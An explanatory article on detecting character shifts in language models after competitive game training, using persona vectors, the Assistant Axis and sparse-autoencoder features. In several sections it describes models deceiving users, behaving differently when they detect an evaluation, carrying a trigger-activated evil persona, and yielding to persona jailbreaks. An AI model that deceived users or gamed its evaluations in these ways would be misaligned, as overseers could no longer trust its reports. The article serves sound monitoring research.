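# Using trait directions in model activations to detect character shifts after competitive reinforcement learning

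## Competitive training, character and model activations

Developers turn large language models into assistants by training them further, partly on examples of good replies and partly on rewards. The rewards can come from games, where a developer has a model play poker or haggle over goods against an opponent and reinforces whatever led to a win. Many such games reward misleading the other player. If an assistant has learned to bluff well this way, its developer needs to know whether it will also deceive people when it goes back to helping them with tax forms and code.

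Developers can check a model's character by questioning it and watching what it does. A newer idea is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Traits such as malice, deceptiveness and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) appear to correspond to directions in those numbers, so a developer could measure a model along such a direction before and after competitive training to see whether it has moved. Whether this would work, and whether it would give a warning before ordinary testing did, depends on how the training works and what it might change.

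### Rewards, opponents and self-play

Reinforcement learning (RL) on a language model repeats a short loop. The model writes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the adjustment as

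Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives response a in situation s, and the gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the weights θ that would make the response more likely. The score Ψ scales this change, and a negative score reverses it, making the response less likely. In practice Ψ is often the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would have received anyway, so a win from an easy position counts for less than a win from a hard one.

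In competitive RL, a model's reward depends on doing better than another agent, whereas with a math problem it depends only on the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The winner receives 1, the loser receives −1, and a draw gives both players 0. The reward arrives only when the game ends and counts for every turn the player took. The update covers the full text of each turn, including the written reasoning. If a model wins a hand after writing a plan to make a weak card look strong, the update makes both the plan and the bet more likely.

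In SPIRAL, one set of weights plays both seats, and an instruction at the top of the input assigns the seat. This is self-play, the method behind earlier game programs such as AlphaGo. The opponent improves whenever the learner does, whereas a fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses that a learner can get by on exploiting. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other seat's moves as part of the environment. This separation is necessary because the return averaged over both seats of such a game is always zero. It also makes training harder to monitor, because the average reward rises as the model learns in ordinary RL, but the average over both seats stays flat here however the model changes.

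Self-play and competitive RL overlap, but each can occur without the other. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) count as self-play both single models that set and grade their own exercises and pairs of agents that cooperate, and neither requires a loser. Training against a fixed opponent is competitive but isn't self-play.

Games with hidden information give players a reason to deceive. Li and colleagues have a language model write new games from three templates. Two of these, betting and negotiation over privately valued goods, give each player something to conceal. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf side and survive by hiding it. This work mostly aims to build skills that carry over to other tasks, rather than to improve play.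 Liu and colleagues, for example, use competition to develop habits of reasoning that they expect to help with mathematics and other subjects. The worry is that other habits, such as deception, might carry over too.

### Skill, context and character

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates capabilities, such as being able to deceive reliably, from dispositions, such as tending to deceive. It raises the possibility that training which selects agents for their performance relative to others could favor selfishness, dishonesty or spite. The argument is by analogy with evolution, which may have favored these traits in humans.

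The bluffing assistant may only have become better at the game. In that case, it bluffs when the rules reward bluffing and is as honest with users as before.

The model may instead have undergone a context-bound shift, a change in disposition that appears only in settings similar to its training. For example, it might invent a rival bidder when selling a used car for a user or bargaining with another company's software agent, but still answer questions about tax forms truthfully.

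The model may instead have undergone a character shift, a change that appears outside the training setting. For example, it might falsely claim to have run a test on the user's code, even when it has no opponent and nothing to win.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "character" in a similar sense, for stable behavioral tendencies that hold across contexts, and reserves "persona" for what the model shows in a given context. A model may have acquired a bad character and still behave well on most inputs because they don't trigger it. Until someone happens on a prompt that does, its behavior looks like that of a model that has changed only in certain contexts, or one that hasn't changed at all. There is also no sharp line between settings that resemble a card table and those that don't, so a developer has to draw one before testing.

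Bluffing during play does not distinguish between these outcomes, because it would occur under all of them. In Kuhn poker, for example, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the higher card wins. A player may bet one more chip, which the other must match or fold. If a player with the queen faces a bet, folding loses one chip, while calling wins two if the bettor has the jack and loses two if the bettor has the king. If p is the chance that the bettor has the jack, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), which equals −1, the value of folding, when p = 1/4. If the bettor never bluffs, a player with the queen can fold every time, so the bettor wins only the opening chip with a king. If more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs, the player with the queen does better by calling, and the bettor loses two chips on each called bluff instead of the one lost by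 giving up the hand. The payoffs alone therefore set the balance at one bluff for every three bets with the king.

Bluffing also appears in programs that have nothing we would call a character. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) reports it both in an algorithm that computes a strategy from the structure of the game and in a small RL agent that learns by trial and error. Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. Its co-developer Noam Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that a player who bets only on good hands tells opponents when to fold. Facebook AI likewise describes the task as balancing the probability of bluffing against the probability of betting with a strong hand.

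Unlike Pluribus, language models are trained on a great deal of text about liars. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, its first long training on predicting existing text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the effect of rewarding a response depends on what sort of character would give it in that situation. In the paper's comparison, praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act.

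Honest people bluff at poker, so bluffing under stated rules, like acting in a school play, need not indicate a dishonest character. A lie about one's lowest acceptable price is harder to classify, especially if the prompt never mentions a game. The persona account therefore predicts that the framing of the game matters as well as the amount of deception. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Still, the concern that competitive training could shift a model's character has some basis, because researchers have observed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad misbehavior.

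### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists for the current token and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the list it received:

new list = old list + the layer's contribution

The residual stream is a running total that each layer adds to, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on games. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation in its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers.

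An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, start from the hypothesis that concepts people can recognize, such as toxicity, correspond to directions in this space. Two dimensions are enough for a picture. Imagine activations of only two numbers each, and plot them on graph paper. Those from honest replies cluster around the point (1, 1), and those from deceptive replies around (5, 4). The arrow from the first center to the other runs 4 to the right and 3 up, so its length is 5. That arrow is a trait direction for deceptiveness. (Researchers compute trait directions in several ways, of which the difference between two averages is the simplest.)

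The projection of a new activation is the position along the arrow's line where a perpendicular from the activation's point lands. For a point (x, y) it is (4x + 3y)/5, which gives 1.4 at the center of the honest cluster and 6.4 at the center of the deceptive one. The points (3, 2) and (0, 6) are well apart, but both have a projection of 3.6 because the projection ignores movement at right angles to the arrow. In a real model, the topic and language of a reply would ideally vary only at right angles to the arrow, so that they don't affect the projection.

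Karlekar and colleagues distinguish between using a trait direction for measurement and using it for intervention, or steering. Steering means adding or subtracting the direction while the model generates text, to test its effect on behavior.

To learn whether training on games has changed a model's character, a developer needs to check whether its projections onto trait directions have shifted in ordinary conversations, such as those about tax forms or code. A bluff during a game may well produce a high projection on deceptiveness, because bluffing means misleading someone, but that projection would be no more evidence of a change in character than the bluff itself.

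### What behavioral tests can miss

Testing the model's honesty directly is simpler when the change is large, but detecting a small change takes many conversations. Suppose that game training leaves a model that deceives the user in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations will contain no deception about 90 percent of the time, yet over a million conversations the model will deceive users about 100 times. To rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs roughly 30,000 conversations without a lie, and a judge able to catch any lie that occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes the general point that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

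Any such rate also holds only for the kind of inputs used to measure it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) draws this conclusion from recent evaluations and adds that they measure rare behavior only coarsely. Testing a model on homework questions, for example, doesn't show how it would behave in the used-car sale. Context-bound shifts are the easiest to miss, because nobody can list in advance every situation that the model will treat as a contest.

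The model may also recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that this can skew results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because it remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable. Game training might make this problem worse, since poker rewards players for adjusting to what their opponents can see, but this is conjecture.

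An internal reading might avoid some of these problems. A projection gives a graded number for every token of every reply, including truthful ones, so a small drift in the average could show up while outright lies are still too rare to find. If the average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 400 independent replies from each version of the model are enough to detect the change 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. The developer can repeat the measurement on every saved copy of the model during training, without relying on what the model writes about itself. The hope is to gain lead time, which is how much earlier in training the internal reading crosses its alarm threshold than a behavioral test does. However, a drift could have a harmless cause, such as a terser style picked up from writing game moves.

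This approach assumes that the trait is present in the activations even when it does not show in the reply. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If the model represents a deceitful Assistant using representations it formed while reading about deceitful people, then a direction found from examples of human deceit should still detect deceit after further training. They also point out that current methods may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. If nothing in an ordinary prompt activates the dormant character that Su and colleagues describe, the projection onto the trait direction may look as normal as the reply, so measuring activations on ordinary prompts could also miss that character.

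## How a persona vector is extracted and read

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard method for finding a trait direction. A person only has to describe the trait in ordinary words, and language models then write the test material and grade the answers. The vector is the difference between two averages of the model's activations. Later researchers have made small changes to the method, and a few of those changes matter when comparing a model before and after training.

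### From a description to a vector

The first step is to turn the description into prompts. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions at the top of a conversation), forty questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair tells the model being studied to show the trait, and the other tells it to suppress the trait. The questions are meant to let the trait show without naming it. For malice, which this literature usually calls "evil", several groups use a question about what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and the other half to test it.

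The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which makes 100 answers per trait. In the paper's example, the evil answer to the wallet question is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

Models don't always follow the prompt, so a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. If half the "evil" answers were polite refusals, the vector would partly point toward refusing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also score coherence and drop any answer that fails either check. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, keep a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

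Sometimes no examples pass this filter. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the recipe on 53 traits in two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any positive examples when the word "evil” appeared in the system prompt, so Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from an amoral variant of the model that someone else had fine-tuned and published. The variant's answers had an average evil score of 56 under the evil prompts and 4 under the opposite ones. Adding the vector to the original model raised its evil score to about 62 at the most responsive layer. A developer who wants to track malice in a well-behaved model may also have to extract the vector from a variant. This assumes that the two versions represent malice along roughly the same direction, and the original model's response to the vector is some evidence that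 they do.

For each remaining answer, the researchers record the activation at every answer token and average these into a single list of numbers. *SYNC* (2026) explains that they are averaged because the whole answer carries a persona, not any one token. The average also reflects the prompt, because a model computes each activation partly from earlier ones. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions when it processes the 101st token of a text. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists two alternatives, the average over the prompt's tokens and the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the model begins its answer. It uses the answer average, as most of this work does.

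Write h+ for the averaged activation of an answer that shows the trait and h− for that of an answer that doesn't. The persona vector at a given layer is

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Subtracting the two means cancels whatever the two groups of answers have in common, such as the topics of the questions. The resulting vector contains the trait and anything else that consistently separates the groups. If the evil answers are also shorter and ruder, the vector will also partly reflect length and rudeness. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) removed one such difference by trimming their data until sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations had the same average length. The system prompts also differ between the groups, so the vector mixes the effect of being told to be evil with the effect of having written something evil.

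Each layer yields its own vector, so a developer has to choose one. A common method is to steer with the vector from each of several layers and keep the one that changes behavior most. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this was most often layer 20 for Qwen3-8B and layer 15 for gpt-oss-20b. *Persona Matters* uses the layer halfway through the model. The best layer for changing behavior may not be the best for measuring it. A developer should at least choose the layer before looking at the trained model, because with dozens of layers, one will probably show a shift by chance.

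### From a vector to a reading

The projection of an activation a onto the vector v is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product a · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing it by ‖v‖, the length of v, gives the score. Sun and Zhang leave out the division, so every score on a given vector is multiplied by ‖v‖. This doesn't matter with a single vector, but it makes scores on different vectors hard to compare.

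This example shows the whole calculation using invented activations of only three numbers each. Suppose the model answers each of two questions twice, once deceptively and once honestly.

| | Deceptive answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Question 2 | (2, 4, 4) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 3, 3) | (1, 2, 1) |

Subtracting the honest mean from the deceptive mean gives v = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The projection onto v is (6 + 3 + 6)/3 = 5 for the deceptive mean and (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2 for the honest mean. A new answer with the activation (2, 3, 1) has a projection of (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3, which is a third of the way from the honest mean to the deceptive one.

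A projection of 3 can't be interpreted without those two reference points. The typical size of activations also varies between models, by a factor of about 80 among those in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Before comparing models, the paper divides each shift by the size of the original model's average activation.

Several studies suggest that projections follow the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and the projections rose roughly in line with the level. Su and colleagues trained a model to turn evil only when its input contained a trigger. Its projections onto the evil vector matched the judge's scores and were high only with the trigger, which supports the concern that ordinary prompts can miss a dormant character. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and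 colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait the model then shows.

In all of these tests, however, the words in the prompt or the answer changed along with the projection. The tests therefore support the projection as a measure of a trait the model openly expresses, but they don't show that the projection detects anything a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

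### Steering as a causal check

A direction can correlate with a trait without playing any part in producing it. Researchers check for this by steering:

new activation = old activation + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. If v matters to the behavior, the answers should change in the expected way. When Feng and colleagues steered toward carelessness, the judge's score rose from 2.8 with no steering to 83.8 at α = 1 and 96.2 at α = 2. The score for self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at α = 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. This is a problem here because selfishness is one of the traits that competition seems most likely to encourage, and the steering result doesn't show whether the vector is poor or the model represents self-interest well enough but resists acting on it.

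Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disrupt a model, so the check also needs a random vector of the same length for comparison. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a small set of directions that separate reckless from careful speakers. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, while a random addition of equal size had no such effect. Nadaf also removed the directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the final rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing an equally large set of random directions changed nothing. However, removing the persona directions was not selective, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data. Zeng and colleagues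 ran no random-vector controls, so they limit their claims to behavior.

Even when steering with a vector succeeds in a well-controlled experiment, that doesn't show the vector is the only one that would work. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy using vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, that were not built to target sycophancy. The best of them achieved 68 to 98 percent of the reduction from a purpose-built vector. Yet the absolute cosine between the role vectors and the purpose-built one never exceeded 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that successful steering does not determine a unique vector.

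Two vectors for the same trait can be nearly perpendicular, which matters more for measurement than for control. Someone who only wants a less sycophantic model can use whichever vector works. But projections onto the two vectors can move independently, so after training, one might rise, suggesting a drift toward sycophancy, while the other stays the same. Steering can therefore show that a direction is related to a trait without showing that a rise in the projection means a rise in the trait.

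### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer asks a model the same question about a tax form before and after game training. The model before training, M, writes the answer y, and the model after training, M′, writes y′. For any model and text, s(model, text) is the average projection of the model's activations onto the persona vector as it processes the text. The most direct comparison, s(M′, y′) − s(M, y), changes both the text and the model that processes it.

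To separate the two changes, the developer can also run the old answer y through M′ and record the activations as if M′ had written it. Then

s(M′, y′) − s(M, y) = [s(M′, y′) − s(M′, y)] + [s(M′, y) − s(M, y)]

The two sides are equal because the s(M′, y) terms cancel. The first bracket is the text part, in which the same model processes two different answers. The second is the processing part, in which two models process the same answer.

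Suppose the projections onto a deceptiveness vector come out as follows (again, the numbers are invented).

| | Old answer y | New answer y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Old model M | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| New model M′ | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The total change is 1.5, of which the text part is 3.5 − 2.4 = 1.1 and the processing part is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4.

The text part would be zero if M′ had written exactly what M wrote. When it isn't zero, the answers differ, and the developer can read both. Projection may score them faster or more precisely than the method the developer would otherwise use, but the difference it scores is in the text. A model with no connection to the training can therefore do this scoring. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran messages from AI agents through a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B and projected the resulting activations onto trait vectors.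 This measures the messages, not what happened inside the agents beyond what they wrote.

The processing part uses the same text y for both models, so any shift in it must come from the changed weights. If game training had altered M′ but M′ still wrote the same honest answers about tax forms, only the processing part could show the change.

The difference between the two answers is 0.9 when measured in M and 1.1 when measured in M′. The extra 0.2 arises because M′ responds more strongly to the new wording, so it is a change in processing that was counted in the text part. The developer can separate it by filling in all four cells of the table, which splits the total into 0.9 for the change in text measured in M, 0.4 for the change in processing of the old answer, and 0.2 for the interaction between the two.

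Activations on identical text can differ in ways that relate to character. Nadaf had a model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports, and obtained similar directions each time. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001. About 82 percent of what they shared lay outside the corresponding directions for writing style.

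Nadaf changed the prompt and kept the weights fixed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead compared models with different weights on the same text. It took 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes, and measured how each one's activations differed from those of its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

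So the processing part contains a detectable trace, but it may reflect the subject of the training rather than its effect on character. In a model trained on a million hands of poker, the activations might shift slightly toward cards and betting on every text it processes. Since poker involves a lot of misleading people, that shift could well raise the deceptiveness reading even if the model were as honest as before. *Narrow Finetuning* attributes the traces it reports to overfitting on very uniform data, and mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed them. A varied set of games might therefore leave a weaker trace than poker alone.

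Where the developer takes the reading also matters. *Trait-space Monitoring* runs 115 fixed, neutral prompts through each saved copy of a model and reads the activation at the last input token, before the model has written anything. It uses trait directions taken from the model before training. Because the text is always the same, any shift in the readings comes from a change in how the model processes it.

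A direction extracted before further training may be unreliable at the last prompt token. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using simple classifiers that each read activations along one direction. On the tokens of a text, a classifier trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other. At the last prompt token it was less accurate, especially in deeper layers, although a newly trained classifier could still detect the information there. A projection at that position might therefore change because the model encodes the trait differently, even if the trait itself hasn't changed. The tokens of a fixed answer look safer to use. However, these classifiers detected properties such as a text's authorship rather than traits, and a round of game training probably changes a model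 less than all of post-training does.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector can only detect a trait that someone thought to describe. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, without requiring a named trait.

They drew up 275 roles, among them consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. Five system prompts and 240 questions per role gave 1,200 answers for each. A judge removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the average activation over the remaining ones became that role's vector. The same questions without a role gave an average for the model's default character, the Assistant. The axis is then

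Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

A high projection onto the Assistant Axis means that the model is close to its default character. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the default answers. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. This direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of all three models studied, versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Likeness to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main way characters differ inside these models, and not a product of the subtraction used to compute the axis.

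As expected, when Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant end, the models claimed to be people with names and birthplaces, or entities that weren't human. At the extreme, some wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering toward the Assistant end made the models resist persona jailbreaks, prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to do harm. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. Keeping the projection above a minimum during generation cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

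Positions on the axis also changed over the course of a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like talks and discussions about the nature of AI. The position depended most on the latest user message. *ContextEcho* (2026) suggests that models can also drift in longer coding sessions. After 23 models had worked through many coding steps as agents, a judge found that some had drifted substantially from their usual manner while others had hardly changed. A fair comparison of M with M′ therefore needs conversations matched for both topic and length, or ordinary drift could be mistaken for an effect of training.

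However, the axis measures only how far a model has moved from the Assistant, so it can't show what the model has become. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, between 0.39 and 0.52, between distance from the Assistant and harmful answers to later requests. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Similarly, a game-trained model that had become a cold, calculating consultant might barely move along the axis, since consultants are near the Assistant end, while an honest model that had picked up card-table banter might move a long way. The axis could detect changes that nobody thought to describe, but a developer would still need persona vectors to tell whether a change was for the worse.

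Many games give the model a role, such as a werewolf or a seller, so it matters how separate that role is from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to break activations into many features, of which few are active at once. The study compared the model's features when the model answered as itself, spoke as an assigned persona and wrote a story about characters. After heavy filtering, the Assistant and the assigned personas shared 30, 44 and 24 features at an early, a middle and a late layer, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Nobody appears to have tested this in games. If the result holds there, a model playing a werewolf still uses much of what makes up the Assistant, so rewards for deception could alter what the Assistant depends on, even though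 the deception belongs to a role.

### Which traits to measure, and in what words

For game training, the natural traits to test for are deceptiveness, malice, ruthlessness, altruism and sycophancy. A developer would have to write some of the trait descriptions from scratch, because even the 53 traits used by Zeng and colleagues don't include deceptiveness or ruthlessness. The description determines the prompts, the questions and the judge's scoring guide, so a loose description gives a vector for something other than the intended trait.

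A description of deceptiveness that suits the bluffing assistant would mention another party who is meant to believe something false, and what the speaker gains from it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* includes truthfulness among its traits, and one of its contrasting pairs asks for an accurate summary of an event in one prompt and for made-up but plausible details in the other. The user asked for the invention, so nobody is deceived, and the resulting vector might respond to fiction and miss a negotiator who lies about the lowest acceptable price. The questions should come from everyday work such as taxes and code, because questions about games would make the vector partly represent games.

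An evil vector can combine several motives for harm. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors form very early in pre-training and still work after post-training. They define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, and they sorted the evil answers by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four motives for harm: as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure. Wounded pride and ideals were rare. A game rewards harm only as a means of winning, so readings along an evil vector that reflects a good deal of sadism could barely change while a model became quite willing to hurt others for an advantage.

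Ruthlessness is closer to what a model might learn from competition, if the trait description defines it as pursuing a goal regardless of the harm to others. The opposite prompt should describe someone who pursues the same goal just as hard but stops when others would get hurt. If it describes someone who gives up easily, the vector will mostly measure persistence, which is a virtue in an assistant.

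A developer should measure both ruthlessness and altruism, because Sun and Zhang, who built an altruism vector, suspect that selfishness is not simply the reverse of altruism. Their description of altruism also specifies help to others "often at a cost or risk to the speaker". An assistant gives up nothing obvious when it explains a tax form, so the vector might detect little altruism in the conversations the developer cares about.

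Competitive training could reduce sycophancy, because the model is learning to beat an opponent, or increase it, because flattery can help in a negotiation. The developer should therefore watch for changes in both directions. Sycophancy may also be more than one trait. Baez and colleagues distinguished giving in to a user's false claim from abandoning a neutral position to adopt the user's opinion, and built a vector for each. In Gemma-3-12B the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Liu and colleagues trained on games, they were close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.11. When tested on opinions in the Llama model, a classifier trained on false claims ranked a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and 92 percent for a classifier trained on opinions.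 A developer who checked that model with a vector built only from false claims could easily miss an increase in echoing users' opinions.

Adding more vectors covers more possibilities but produces more false alarms. With five independent traits, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. In practice the traits overlap. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pre-training, which suggests that the two are linked. If both rise after game training, the developer may be looking at a single change, which could be only an increase in impoliteness.

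## Misaligned-persona features and early warning in fine-tuned models

The best-known claim that a model's activations can reveal misalignment before a behavioral test does comes from OpenAI. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and found a feature in the activations that rose even in some models that scored zero on their main misalignment test. Those models learned through supervised fine-tuning, by imitating example answers, rather than by competing for reward. How useful the result is for competitive RL depends on what "early" meant in the experiments and whether anyone measured the same feature during RL.

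### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior went away. Nadaf stresses that the two datasets are nearly identical and differ only in implied intent. A bluff under stated rules is similar to the security course in that the context makes the behavior legitimate, so this control gives some support to the idea that the framing of a game matters.

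Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment can also come from training on data other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car repair, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One subtly wrong answer tells someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on the correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on wrong answers about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi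 scheme and counterfeiting.

The misalignment score is the share of a model's answers to 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, that a judge model rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice. Wang and colleagues resampled answers that were incoherent, off-topic, absurd or refusals. The original GPT-4o scored 0 percent. Training on insecure code raised the score to 17.7 percent, and training on subtly wrong health advice raised it to 61.5 percent.

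Such figures depend heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The figures also depend on how misalignment is defined. Wang and colleagues count malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment, so an assistant that falsely claimed to have run a test on the user's code would probably score zero.

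### Model diffing in four steps

To find what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a short sum:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. The SAE here has 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 are active on any one token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed text of the kind used in pre-training, because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form there. Unlike a persona vector, an SAE doesn't require anyone to name a trait beforehand, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. A fixed SAE also has no feature for anything a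 model learns to represent only during fine-tuning.

The researchers first run both models on the 44 evaluation prompts. For each feature, they average its activity over all tokens outside the system message, then subtract the old model's average from the new model's.

They then rank the features by their average rise across nine models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.

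Wang and colleagues next tested the top 1,000 features by steering. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at 0.4 times the activations' typical size, kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, and tried those at a range of strengths. For each, they used the greatest strength at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. They also subtracted the directions in the misaligned models to see whether behavior improved, and ten features stood out across these tests.

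Finally, the researchers interpreted the ten directions by reading the texts on which each was most active, with help from another model, and by checking which words each made more likely.

Nine features rose more than #10, but none of them made the final ten. A large rise in a feature is therefore weak evidence of harm until someone has steered the model with it.

### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on behavior. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about strafing a crowd and a fan-fiction schemer plotting to trap a boy into marriage. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character free of rules. Its activation was higher on such a prompt than on an ordinary one 96 percent of the time, and higher than on other kinds of jailbreak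 93 percent of the time. Steering GPT-4o toward the feature produced a comically evil character and a misalignment score of 57 percent. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because of its link to a type of character.

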